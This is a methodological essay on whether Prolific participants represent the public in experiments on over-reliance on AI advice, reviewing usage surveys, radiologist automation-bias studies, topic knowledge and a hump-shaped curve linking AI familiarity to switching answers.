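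Even small changes in wording can make a comparison invalid. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) began a monthly series in which the highest answer option is "5 or more days". The March question had a separate option for six or seven days, so a researcher who wants to compare participants with the public in March needs to ask them the March question.

Random recruitment doesn't guarantee an accurate picture of the public either. Of the panel members Pew invited in February 2026, 87% responded, but refusals and dropouts at earlier stages reduce the overall response rate to 3%. If people who stay on survey panels are keener on technology than those who leave, and weighting doesn't correct for this difference, even Pew's figures will overstate AI use.

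In *Gaps in large language model awareness, usage, and perceptions*, Angrisani, Casanova and colleagues (2026) analysed two waves of another probability survey, covering 12,224 US residents. They found that men, younger people, graduates, people with higher incomes and Democratic-leaning respondents used language models more. People with above-average cognitive ability, internet literacy and openness to experience were also more likely to use them. The Prolific sample in the Sentience Institute survey had greater AI experience, which fits its education and politics but not its lower reported incomes. Prolific sets no quotas for cognitive ability or internet literacy, which may matter more for over-reliance because both could help people notice a wrong answer.

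### The public or chatbot users?

Recent experiments on Prolific have recruited many heavy users of generative AI. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether people scrutinise a chatbot's recommendations less after it has asked them clarifying questions. Of their 180 participants, 91 reported using generative AI daily, 56 weekly, 26 monthly and seven rarely.

In total, 51% of Zheng and colleagues' participants were daily users, about twice the 24% that Pew found among all adults. But among chatbot users in the Pew survey, 49% used one about once a day or more. On this measure, Zheng and colleagues' participants closely resemble American chatbot users rather than the American public as a whole. The comparison is rough because Zheng and colleagues do not report which country their participants lived in, none was older than 48, and their question covered generative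 AI tools in general. When Ipsos counted days of use instead, only 16% of past-week users had used AI on six or seven days.

In December 2025, Enock and Margetts surveyed 2,002 UK adults for *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026). They used Prolific's representative sample tool, which matched participants to the population on age, gender and region, and found that 92.7% had used a language model. They cite two other UK surveys in which the figure was lower, at 58% in one by Ipsos for the BBC, published in February 2026, and 40% in one from 2025.

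The rise from 40% to 58% shows how quickly these figures go out of date, but the Prolific and BBC surveys were close enough in time that growth in use is unlikely to explain the 35-point gap between them. Enock and Margetts call their sample nationally representative in their summary, but in their limitations section they warn that it is probably more familiar with generative AI than the public, and that its rates of use are unlikely to represent the country as a whole. The sample was also highly educated, with 58.9% holding a degree, and 89% rated their own digital skills as good or very good.

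The gap also narrows if the target population is people who already use language models. About 68% of the whole Prolific sample used one at least weekly, compared with 35% in the BBC survey. Among people who had ever used one, the shares were 73% in the Prolific sample and about 60% in the BBC survey. The Prolific sample differs most in how few of its members have never used a language model.

Leaving out non-users probably makes a sample more trusting. Pew asked Americans who do not use chatbots why not, and 45% said a major reason was that they don't trust chatbots to give accurate information. In the British survey, regular users had roughly three to four and a half times the odds of trusting information from language models, depending on the topic. Enock and Margetts found that 63% to 71% of their sample trusted such information at least somewhat on topics such as health, elections and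 public services. The figure for the whole British public is probably lower, although neither survey directly compared trust among Prolific participants with trust among a probability sample.

Whether a study needs participants who don't use chatbots depends on its conclusion. A study of how current ChatGPT users handle its mistakes can leave them out. A study of AI summaries in search results needs to include them, because people see those summaries without choosing to use a chatbot. They are also needed in a study of employees whose company is about to give everyone an AI assistant, since many of those employees may never have used one.

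### How researchers narrow the sample

Prolific participants choose studies from a list, and researchers decide how their studies are described there. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, surveyed 960 Americans on Prolific about failures of generative AI. They say their sample was unlikely to match the population in familiarity with the technology, partly because the study's title named the topic. People who found AI dull or unpleasant could pick another study. A neutral title would help, as long as the consent form still explains what participants will do.

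Some researchers exclude non-users on purpose. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) surveyed 109 people on Prolific about the hidden instructions that companies give to chatbots, and required them to have used conversational AI before. This requirement suits a study about experiences of chatbots, but it also tends to exclude older people, because roughly three quarters of Americans aged 65 and over never use chatbots. Only five of the 109 participants, who came from 19 countries, were 65 or older.

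*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested whether showing a language model's uncertainty changes how people use its answers to difficult medical questions. Participants had to live in the United States, hold a degree, know the basics of data analysis and have used language models, and they could not work in a medical occupation. Of the 275 people recruited, 192 remained after screening and attention checks.

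Villavicencio and colleagues wanted participants who could understand the medical information and the uncertainty display but could not answer from their own knowledge. These aims are sensible for comparing displays, but the filters exclude most American adults, who do not have a degree, and the doctors and nurses who might use such a tool at work. The findings apply most directly to people with a degree, some experience of AI and no medical job.

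Without any uncertainty display, these participants agreed with 47.2% of the AI's wrong answers. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, agreement with wrong answers ranged from 68.2% to 82.8%, depending on the type of reply. The difference could come from participants' education or data skills, but it could also come from the task. Villavicencio and colleagues asked about a different subject and gave participants a web search tool, which Kim and colleagues did not allow. A researcher would have to run the same task with and without the screening filters to find out how much of the difference, if any, is due to screening.

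Filters for data quality may change the sample too. Zheng and colleagues required participants to have an approval rate above 99% and at least 200 completed studies. In their sample, 143 of 180 people said they always or often compare options and check details themselves when working with AI. That high share could reflect the filter or people's wish to appear careful. In a pilot with 21 people, only six noticed when the chatbot's recommendation broke a stated requirement, so self-reports of checking are a poor substitute for observing it.

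Researchers can instead recruit inexperienced people and adapt the questionnaire for them. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 Americans, available in English and Spanish. A market research agency recruited the respondents to match the census on age, gender, ethnicity, region and household income. Among them, 163 knew nothing about generative AI or first heard of it during the survey. The researchers skipped the questions about AI use for these people but still asked about their attitudes and gave them an exercise in marking text. An experiment on over-reliance could also include such people, since they can read a chatbot's answer and decide whether to accept it without having used one before.

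### Why a sample from 2023 is out of date

A sample that matched chatbot users in 2023 would not match them now. On Pew's panel, 18% of adults had used ChatGPT in July 2023, 23% in early 2024 and 34% in early 2025. In February 2026, 44% said they use it. The 2026 survey asked whether people "ever use" ChatGPT rather than whether they had ever used it, but the change in wording probably explains little of the rise.

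By these figures, at least 26 of every 44 users in 2026, or about 59%, had not yet tried ChatGPT in July 2023. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people who started by July 2023 accept 50% of a chatbot's wrong answers and people who started later accept 70%. An experiment on users in July 2023 would have found an acceptance rate of 50%. By February 2026, the rate among users would be about 62%, even if no individual's rate had changed.

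Individual users do gain experience, however. Someone who first tried a chatbot in 2023 may have used it for three years and seen many of its mistakes. According to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share of Americans who use AI daily at work rose from 15% in April 2025 to 23% in November, while the share who never use it at work fell from 58% to 45%. People labelled "experienced" in a 2023 study may have had only a few months of occasional use.

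Figures for the public's AI use can change within three months. PPC Land's *65% of Americans now use AI weekly* (2026) describes a tracking survey in which weekly use of ChatGPT rose from 36% to 43% of US adults between February and May 2026, and weekly use of Gemini rose from 25% to 38%. In May, 65% had used an AI platform in the past week, according to *AI Usage in America* (2026) by SSRS, the company behind the survey. Growth since March explains only part of the gap between that figure and the 50% in the Ipsos survey, because the tracking survey had already found more ChatGPT and Gemini users in February than Ipsos did in March. A researcher judging how unusual a Prolific sample is therefore needs a population figure that comes from about the same month and is based on a matching question.

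A Prolific sample from 2024 may be a poor guide to the public of 2026, even if both contain the same share of chatbot users. The share of Americans who use chatbots is moving towards the 64% of Prolific participants who had conversed with an AI in late 2024. But Angrisani and colleagues found that the gaps in use between social groups did not shrink over the year between their two waves, and in many cases seemed to be widening. Early users also differed from other people in education, cognitive ability and openness to experience, and people who start later will not acquire these traits just by using a chatbot.

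## Topic knowledge: do people who know the subject rely on AI differently?

The second premise of the argument about Prolific is that the trait in question, here topic knowledge, changes over-reliance. Much of the direct evidence comes from professionals, especially radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. Experienced radiologists usually accept less wrong advice than inexperienced ones, but in some studies they still accept a lot of it, and in others they also reject much of the correct advice.

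### Knowledge, skill, education and confidence

Topic knowledge often goes with task skill, general education and confidence, but it is different from all three. Task skill is how well someone makes a particular kind of judgement. A bartender may be good at guessing whether customers are over 21 without knowing any facts about ageing, and a botanist may know a plant family well but misidentify a blurred photograph. General education is broader than topic knowledge or task skill, and a law degree is little help in reading a medical scan. Confidence is how sure people are of their own answers, and it can be high even when they know very little.

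Researchers often measure knowledge by asking participants to rate their own, but these ratings may reflect confidence instead. Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues (2023), in *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge*, had 201 Prolific participants identify 32 plants and animals from photographs, before and after seeing an AI's ranked suggestions. Participants also rated their ability to identify plants and animals on six-point scales. Before they saw the suggestions, each extra point of self-rated animal knowledge was associated with seven percentage points more confidence but only two percentage points more accuracy. For plants, confidence rose by five percentage points and accuracy by one. Participants rated themselves after the task, so the ratings may partly reflect how well they thought they had done.

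Confidence can also change reliance when knowledge plays no part. In one experiment in *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), 403 people learned that they would estimate where a US state ranked in number of departing airline passengers. Before finding out which state, they chose whether their bonus would depend on an algorithm's estimate or a human one. When the human estimate would come from another participant, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when it would be their own. They could not have known the answer to a question they had not yet seen, but on average they expected their own estimates to be more accurate than other people's.

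### How knowledge can change reliance

Topic knowledge can reduce agreement with wrong advice in three ways. People may already know the right answer, which raises p, the share who are right before they see the advice. They may notice a mistake in the AI's reasoning, which lowers s, the share of right first answers that people abandon for wrong advice. Or they may feel they need no help and discount all of the AI's advice.

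| What knowledge does | Final agreement with wrong advice | Right first answers abandoned (s) | Wrong first answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| More people are right at the start | Falls | No change | No change |
| People spot the AI's errors | Falls | Falls | No change, or rises |
| People discount all advice | Falls | Falls | Falls |

Final agreement falls in every case, so a study that measures only final agreement cannot show how knowledge lowered it. Only the measure in the last column distinguishes people who spot errors from people who discount all advice.

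### When experience protects radiologists

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested 27 radiologists with different amounts of experience. Each read 50 mammograms and rated them on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks. A suggested rating came with each scan. The radiologists believed that it came from a new AI system, but the system was simulated. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the results by experience:

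| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones. But they still gave the wrong rating in more than half of these cases, despite averaging over 15 years of experience, according to the trade magazine Inside Precision Medicine. A general habit of discounting advice cannot fully explain their advantage, because they were no less accurate than their colleagues when the suggestion was right, and such a habit would have made them less accurate.

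The radiologists did not answer before seeing the AI's suggestions, so the results do not show whether the very experienced group knew more at the start or was harder to mislead. Suppose 60% of each group would have been right without help. Then the wrong suggestions misled about 67% of the inexperienced radiologists who would have been right, and 24% of the very experienced ones. If instead 40% of the inexperienced and 80% of the very experienced would have been right, the figures are 51% and 43%, and most of the gap between the groups comes from prior knowledge.

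A smaller study of brain scans includes the missing comparison. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, in the same 20 cases with and without AI. In some cases, the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated these cases as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 with the false alarm on the screen. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

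Without AI, all three groups recognised these cases as unremarkable about equally often, so the experienced readers did not start with more right answers. They must have either spotted the AI's mistakes or discounted its advice, but the false-alarm figures cannot show which. Each group had only 30 readings, so a few different decisions would noticeably change the result for very experienced readers.

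Expertise also seems to help people resist wrong advice from language models. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* (2026) describes a study in which Song and colleagues gave 10 readers diagnostic suggestions, with reasons, for 100 chest scans. Greater expertise was associated with 46% lower odds of accepting a wrong suggestion, and greater confidence with 20% lower odds, in an analysis that separated the two traits. More persuasive reasons made readers reject fewer correct suggestions, but raised the odds of accepting a wrong one by 71% for each step up in the reasons' quality. Greater expertise was also associated with about twice the odds of what the team counted as adequate interaction with the model, so the experts weren't simply ignoring it.

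### When experts reject correct advice

In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues studied eight practising radiologists diagnosing prostate cancer from MRI scans. For each of 75 scans, the radiologists decided whether there was clinically significant cancer, saw the AI's diagnosis and then gave a final answer. The researchers checked the answers against biopsy results. The radiologists were right in 63.2% of cases on their own and 66.2% with the AI, while the AI alone was right in 69.3%.

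The eight radiologists made 600 final diagnoses, and the AI was wrong in 184 of these cases. The radiologists had been right at first in 72 of the 184 and switched to the AI's wrong diagnosis in only eight, so s was 11%. In the other 112, they had made the same wrong diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and they kept it. Counting these cases too, their final answer matched the AI's in 120 of the 184, or 65%. That measure makes them look nearly as over-reliant as Kim and colleagues' Prolific participants, whose lowest figure was 68%, because it includes mistakes the radiologists had made before seeing the AI's answer.

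The radiologists were also reluctant to take good advice. When their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they corrected it in 29 of 109 cases (27%). That is 16 points higher than their rate of switching to wrong advice, close to the 14-point gap in the datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled. The radiologists were less willing to follow the AI than the people in those datasets, but little better at judging when they should. This comparison is rough because the tasks differed and the radiologists' rate of switching to wrong advice is based on only eight changed answers.

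Chen and colleagues describe this under-reliance as similar to what earlier studies found with crowdworkers. The under-reliance persisted after feedback. At least 30 days after the first round, the same radiologists were told how accurate they and the AI had been, then read 100 scans with the AI's diagnosis visible from the start. On the 50 scans that appeared in both rounds, they were right 64.7% of the time, compared with 65.7% in the first round and 70.0% for the AI alone.

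A much larger study also found that radiologists did not benefit from a capable AI. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023, revised November 2025), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues recruited 227 radiologists from companies that read scans remotely. The radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without the AI's estimated probability of each condition, and with and without the patient's clinical history. Seeing the clinical history improved their diagnoses on average, but seeing the AI's estimates did not, even though the AI was more accurate than 78% of them.

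The radiologists did take the AI into account, moving their own probability estimates towards its estimates. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's estimates too little weight compared with their own judgement. They also treated those estimates as independent evidence, although both were based on the same X-ray. A rib shadow that looks like a tumour may mislead both the radiologist and the AI, so agreement between them is weaker confirmation than a separate test would provide.

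In the model that Agarwal and colleagues use, giving the AI too little weight reduces its benefit but cannot make the radiologist worse off. Radiologists can end up worse off if they treat the AI's estimate as independent of their own when both draw on the same evidence. In the experiment, the AI's estimates helped radiologists who were unsure and harmed those who were confident. The Prolific participants who judged used-car prices seem to have treated shared evidence as independent too, so this error is not limited to experts.

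These studies had no lay participants, so they can't show that expertise caused the under-reliance. Logg and colleagues gave the same questions and advice to 70 US national security professionals and 301 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, another platform for paid online tasks. Everyone made two geopolitical forecasts, including whether Britain would begin the formal process of leaving the European Union before July 2017. They also did two tasks in which the professionals had no special expertise: forecasting the carmaker Tesla's deliveries and guessing a person's weight from a photograph. Participants made an estimate, received advice they believed came from either an algorithm or other people, and then made a second estimate.

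The lay participants gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The professionals gave little weight to advice from either source, less than the 30% typical in research on advice. This made them less accurate than the lay participants with algorithmic advice, but the two groups were about equally accurate with human advice.

The professionals were also seven years older on average than the lay participants, and 67 of the 70 were men, compared with about half of the lay sample, so expertise may not explain the whole difference. But the result fits discounting better than an ability to spot errors, which should not have made the professionals less accurate.

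### From guessing ages to reading X-rays

Researchers have also checked whether a pattern from a Prolific experiment appears in data on professionals. For *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) recruited 732 Americans on Prolific to estimate the probability that each person in 160 photographs of faces was over 21. For half of the photographs, 493 randomly chosen participants also saw an AI's estimate, while the other 239 worked without AI. The researchers told the first group that the AI was more accurate than the average person but less accurate than the best.

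Caplin and colleagues measured two traits on photographs for which nobody saw the AI's estimate. Ability was the share of faces that a participant classified correctly. This is a task skill, since there is little to know about a stranger's age. The other trait, calibration, was how closely participants' confidence matched their accuracy:

calibration = −|average confidence − accuracy|

A perfectly calibrated person scores zero. An over-confident person who is 80% confident on average but right 65% of the time scores −15 points, and so does an under-confident person who is 60% confident on average but right 75% of the time.

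Less able participants gained more from the AI, and among people of equal ability, those with better-calibrated confidence gained more. Less confident participants lost more when the AI was wrong, which suggests that they deferred to it too readily, while more confident participants lost more when it was right. About 80% of participants were over-confident, and the average over-confidence across the whole sample was 10.6 percentage points.

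In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) looked for the same pattern using only existing data on the 227 radiologists from Agarwal and colleagues' study. Martin also worked on the age-guessing experiment, but these radiologists did not guess ages. A diagnosis counted as correct if it matched the average judgement of five expert radiologists.

| | Prolific participants guessing ages | Radiologists reading chest X-rays |
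|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 65.5% | 90.1% |
| Average gain from AI | 6.9 points | 0.5 points |
| Change in gain for each standard deviation of ability | −2.2 points | −0.7 points |
| Change in gain for each standard deviation of calibration | +1.4 points | +0.5 points |

As with the Prolific participants, radiologists gained more from the AI if they were less accurate or better calibrated. But the size of the benefit differed. A Prolific participant one standard deviation above average in ability, with average calibration, still gained about four points. The same calculation for radiologists gives a loss of about 0.2 points, so a more accurate radiologist could expect no real benefit.

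The evidence for calibration among the radiologists is also fragile. The experiment had three designs, and the relationship was positive in all of them but statistically significant in only one. It was not significant when Martin used another common measure of calibration (p = .238). The first version of Martin's paper, from June 2026, covered only 68 of the radiologists and had "replication" in its title. Martin removed that word from the title in the November revision, which covers all 227.

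The comparison also doesn't test the Prolific result that matters most for over-reliance, which is that under-confident participants apparently defer to the AI when it is wrong. Martin measured the gain in accuracy over all cases, whether the AI was right or wrong. The calibration score treats over-confidence and under-confidence alike, although under-confident people are more likely to accept wrong advice and over-confident people are more likely to reject correct advice. So it remains unclear whether under-confident radiologists defer to a mistaken AI too.

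A pattern that appears in two tasks is less likely to be peculiar to either one. But the comparison cannot show whether the two groups would behave alike on the same task. If radiologists were half as likely as Prolific participants to accept any given mistake, but mistakes about X-rays were twice as convincing as mistakes about faces, both studies would find the same level of over-reliance, and a reader might wrongly conclude that expertise makes no difference. A difference between the studies would be just as hard to interpret, since it could come from the people, the task, or how accurate the AI was.

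*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) has a similar problem. It compares participants who received verbal recommendations from an AI with the radiologists, who received exact probabilities. In both experiments people's beliefs moved towards the advice, but the form of the advice could explain differences in how far they moved. Giving both groups the same task, as Logg and colleagues did, removes these alternative explanations, though other differences between the groups, such as age, remain.

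### Errors inside and just outside an expert's field

The aneurysm study supports the idea that experts are safer than other people when an AI makes a mistake in their own field. The mammography study supports it only partly, because very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the AI's suggestion was wrong. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes another study, in which the AI sometimes failed to flag a cancer. When this happened, the median share of cancers that readers detected fell from 71% to 39%, and eye tracking showed that they spent less time looking at the cancers.

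The kind of error may explain part of the difference. When an AI marks a harmless feature as an aneurysm, an experienced radiologist can examine the mark and recognise the feature. But experience doesn't help if the AI misses a cancer and the radiologist, with no mark to examine, stops searching before looking at it.

Experts have less knowledge to draw on just outside their field. The inexperienced radiologists in the mammography study give some idea of what could happen to a chest-scan specialist reading a mammogram. They had medical training, but only 19.8% of their ratings were correct when the suggestion was wrong. The comparison is imperfect because a chest specialist would have more experience of scans in general.

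The effect could be large even if the expert remained just as sceptical. In an invented example, a heart specialist working without help would correctly answer 90% of the relevant questions about heart drugs but only 50% of those about skin conditions. In both fields, the specialist abandons 10% of right first answers after wrong advice. The specialist would then end up agreeing with 19% of the AI's errors about heart drugs and 55% of its errors about skin conditions. If the specialist were also worse at spotting mistakes about skin conditions and abandoned 30% of right first answers there, the second figure would be 65%.

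Experts may also remain confident outside their field, and could then reject correct advice on the questions where they need it most. The security professionals relied little on advice across four tasks, one of which was guessing a stranger's weight, but the main analysis combined the tasks, so it does not show how much they discounted advice on each one. The evidence that experts are safer is therefore strongest for errors they can check against what they know, and weakest for errors of omission and for questions in neighbouring fields.

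### Which Prolific results depend most on knowledge

Subject knowledge should most affect how often people agree with an AI's wrong answers when the target population works in the field and the study did not record participants' first answers. Villavicencio and colleagues excluded doctors from their experiment on medical questions. Doctors would probably know more of the answers at the start and be better at spotting errors, so they could agree with far fewer of the AI's wrong answers than the participants did.

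Doctors' overall accuracy, however, is a poor guide to how often they will agree with an AI's wrong diagnoses. Without help, the prostate radiologists were right in 63.2% of all cases but in only 39% of the cases that the AI got wrong. The scans that the AI misread were also harder for the radiologists. If 63.2% had also been right at first on the AI's errors, then with s at 11%, they would have agreed with 44% of its wrong diagnoses. They actually agreed with 65%.

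The effects of explanations and uncertainty displays may also depend on knowledge, because people need some understanding of a subject to judge what they are shown. Subramanian and colleagues showed half of their participants the AI's probability for each suggested label. Average confidence across all the photographs barely changed. But for animals, their results imply that the probabilities raised confidence by about 12 percentage points among people who gave themselves the lowest knowledge rating, and lowered it by about eight points among those who gave themselves the highest. Probabilities that barely change average confidence on Prolific could therefore clearly lower it among zoologists. The researchers did not measure over-reliance, which may not change by the same amount as confidence.

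The tendency to under-rely on advice after giving one's own first answer is more likely to carry over to other users, though the amount may differ. The prostate radiologists and the security professionals both gave good advice too little weight, and researchers have found the same among crowdworkers. Knowledge should matter least for questions that neither Prolific participants nor the target population can answer. For example, Kim and colleagues used questions from books of odd facts, and a doctor is unlikely to know much more than anyone else about how South America's population is divided between countries.

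## Familiarity with language models: does experience raise or lower over-reliance?

Experience with AI is different from knowledge of the subject the AI is advising on. Prolific participants have far more experience with AI than the public. Prolific studies therefore overstate the public's over-reliance if this experience makes people accept more wrong answers, and understate it if it makes them accept fewer. Research so far gives some support to both possibilities, partly because researchers use "familiarity" to mean several different things.

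### Four meanings of familiarity

Someone may be familiar with language models because they have heard of them, use them often, understand how they work, or have seen them make mistakes. A teacher may read about ChatGPT every week without using it. An office worker may use it daily to tidy up emails, where factual errors rarely matter, and never find out that it invents references. An engineer may understand how models learn from text but rarely use one. A lawyer who once cited a court ruling that a chatbot made up has learned about errors from experience, which the other three may not have.

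Respondents can take a question such as "How familiar are you with language models?" to mean how well they know the models or how often they use them. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, asked 77 people recruited from two universities about familiarity and frequency of use separately. On five-point scales, participants averaged 3.0 for familiarity with chatbots and 3.8 for how often they used them. Some apparently used chatbots a lot without considering themselves very familiar with them.

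Questionnaires on "AI literacy" (broadly, knowledge and skills relating to AI) separate some of these meanings. *MAILS* (2023), which its developers tested on 300 German-speaking adults, has separate sets of questions on using AI and understanding it. None of its headings covers experience of an AI's mistakes, although that seems the most likely of the four to help people reject a wrong answer.

### What people learn from using a chatbot

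Regular use can teach people where chatbots fail, and this knowledge seems to help. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews a study in which people read descriptions of where an AI tended to go wrong. In three domains, the descriptions helped people catch its errors and rely on it more appropriately. General warnings helped less. In another study, telling medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how they used its diagnostic advice. A user who has learned that chatbots invent references should therefore be better protected against over-reliance than one who knows only that they can be wrong.

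But people learn from errors only if they notice them. Imagine a user who asks a chatbot 1,000 questions and checks one answer in ten. If the chatbot is wrong 20% of the time, the user will find about 20 errors. If it is wrong 2% of the time, the user will find about two. As models improve, regular use may therefore teach people less about the errors models make, and people may reasonably decide to check less often.

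Blanchard and colleagues mention the possibility that regular users come to leave all checking to the system, but treat it as an open question. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes a similar process, in which people who get a fluent answer instantly don't feel the difficulty that would normally prompt them to check it. This seems to affect novices most.

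People who habitually accept a chatbot's answers can score higher on over-reliance, the share of its errors they accept, and still end up with fewer wrong answers if the chatbot is more accurate. If a chatbot is wrong on 20% of questions and its user accepts half of the errors, the user ends up with a wrong answer on 10% of questions. If a better chatbot is wrong on 2% and its user accepts 90% of the errors, the figure is 1.8%. In an experiment like the one by Kim and colleagues, where the AI was wrong half the time, the second user would probably accept many wrong answers.

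### Aircraft identification in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how people with different amounts of AI background respond to AI advice. They predicted that people with no background would distrust AI, that people with a little would follow it too readily because they overestimated their understanding of it, and that people with a lot would know when to question it.

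Survey companies recruited about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples represented each country's adult population, except in Russia and China, where they represented urban adults. Respondents had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They first did five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit. In each of the ten main rounds, they had seven or ten seconds, and the picture hid some or all of the aircraft's identifying features.

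In most of the main rounds, respondents gave an answer, saw a recommendation, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it was right or wrong, and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing. In the remaining rounds, respondents saw no recommendation and their first answer was final. Respondents switched answers in 23% of the rounds with advice.

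Horowitz and Kahn measured AI background with an index from 0 to 1 that combined three scores. Familiarity (two fifths of the index) covered whether people had heard about AI from friends, the news or elsewhere. Experience (two fifths) covered programming and the use of applications that respondents recognised as AI. Knowledge (one fifth) came from two quiz questions, and only 25 of 9,016 people got both fully right.

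The researchers then estimated how often people would switch after AI advice at each level of background, holding other traits at their averages:

| Measure of AI background | Switching at the lowest score | Switching at the peak | Switching at the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity (having heard about AI) | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Experience (programming and use) | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Knowledge (quiz questions) | 22% | 25% | 16% |
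| Overall index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

On every measure, people with middling scores switched more than people with low or high scores. The rise was largest for familiarity, which here meant having heard about AI, not necessarily having used it.

### How a squared term produces the curve

A regression with a single term for background can only show switching rising throughout or falling throughout. To allow for a peak, Horowitz and Kahn added the square of the background score. They worked in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of switching divided by the chance of not switching, which go up and down with the probability itself. With x for the overall index:

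change in log-odds = 1.289x − 1.547x²

When x is small, x² is much smaller, so the first term dominates and switching rises. As x grows, the second term catches up and then overtakes the first. The table starts from the 20% estimated for people with no background:

| Index (x) | 1.289x | 1.547x² | Change in log-odds | Predicted switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| 0.20 | 0.258 | 0.062 | +0.196 | 23% |
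| 0.42 | 0.541 | 0.273 | +0.268 | 25% |
| 0.60 | 0.773 | 0.557 | +0.216 | 24% |
| 0.86 | 1.109 | 1.144 | −0.036 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 1.289 | 1.547 | −0.258 | 16% |

The slope, 1.289 − 2 × 1.547x, equals zero at the peak, so x is about 0.42 there.

The last row is an extrapolation, because the highest score in the data was 0.86. At that score the equation predicts about 19%, so the respondents with the most AI background would switch roughly as often as those with none.

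The falling half of the curve is also less certain than the rising half. The average score was 0.23 and about three quarters of respondents scored below 0.31, so most were below the peak. A squared term always produces a symmetrical curve, which can show a fall even where switching only levels off. In the unadjusted averages, switching peaked at around 0.2 and then declined, so the position of the peak also depends on the method.

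Missing answers may have excluded some of the people who know least about AI. The regression used 26,214 of the 39,903 rounds with AI advice, probably because many respondents skipped questions about their politics or their opinion of AI. People who have no opinion of AI are likely to be among those who know least about it.

### From switching to over-reliance

The advice in this experiment was right half the time, so a change of mind could be good or bad. The switching rate alone can't show whether people with a moderate AI background over-relied more or took more advice of both kinds, right and wrong.

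In an appendix, Horowitz and Kahn partly separate the two by comparing switches from wrong to right answers with switches from right to wrong ones among respondents who did badly in the practice rounds. Switches to the right answer made up about 50% of the total for people with the least AI background, roughly what random switching would produce, and nearly 70% for those with the most. If both groups switched in 20% of rounds, harmful switches would occur in 10% of rounds for the least experienced group and about 6% for the most experienced. The most experienced people may therefore have over-relied less than complete beginners, even though the two groups switched about equally often.

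Skill at recognising aircraft could make little difference in this task. Respondents averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, where guessing would give 2.5, and the main rounds were harder. The experiment is therefore a fairly clean test of willingness to follow advice, but a poor test of whether experienced users are better at spotting a flaw in an answer they can read and think about.

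The adviser was also very unlike a chatbot, since it gave only an identification, with no explanation and no chance to ask a question. Horowitz and Kahn published their paper in 2024 but completed it in June 2023, and Pew found that only 18% of American adults had used ChatGPT by that July, so few respondents can have had much practice with chatbots. The experience score did not measure how often they used AI. The curve also covers only rounds with AI advice, so it might partly reflect how people with different backgrounds respond to any advice, including a human's.

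The experiment also measured trust by asking respondents to rate seven statements about AI, such as whether it is dangerous and whether it is on balance more accurate than humans. Respondents with the lowest trust were the most reluctant to switch after AI advice, and switching generally rose with trust, though not in a straight line. Describing the AI as extensively tested made people with above-average trust substantially more likely to switch, but it made little difference to people with below-average trust. A sample of people who distrust AI could therefore make information about testing look useless.

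People with more AI background also tended to trust AI more, so background may affect switching partly through trust. The regression does not settle this. The coefficient for opinion of AI is small and negative (−0.274), but Horowitz and Kahn do not explain whether a higher score means a better or a worse opinion.

### What a hump means for Prolific samples

If over-reliance follows a hump-shaped curve, researchers cannot predict the direction of the error from knowing only that Prolific participants are more familiar with AI than the public. If the fitted curve is accurate, a sample that scores 0.4 switches more than a public that scores 0.1 (25% compared with 22%), but a sample that scores 0.8 switches less than a public that scores 0.4 (21% compared with 25%). If the public scores 0.1 and the sample 0.7, on opposite sides of the peak, both switch about 22% of the time despite the large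 difference in background.

The direction of the difference between Prolific participants and the public can also change over time. As more of the public starts using chatbots, the average person may move up the left side of the curve and over-rely more, while people who were already near the peak move past it and over-rely less. A Prolific study that overstated the public's over-reliance in 2023 could understate it a few years later. Møller and colleagues suspect that Prolific participants over-rely more than the public, and Bink and colleagues suspect the opposite. Both could be right about different populations or different years.

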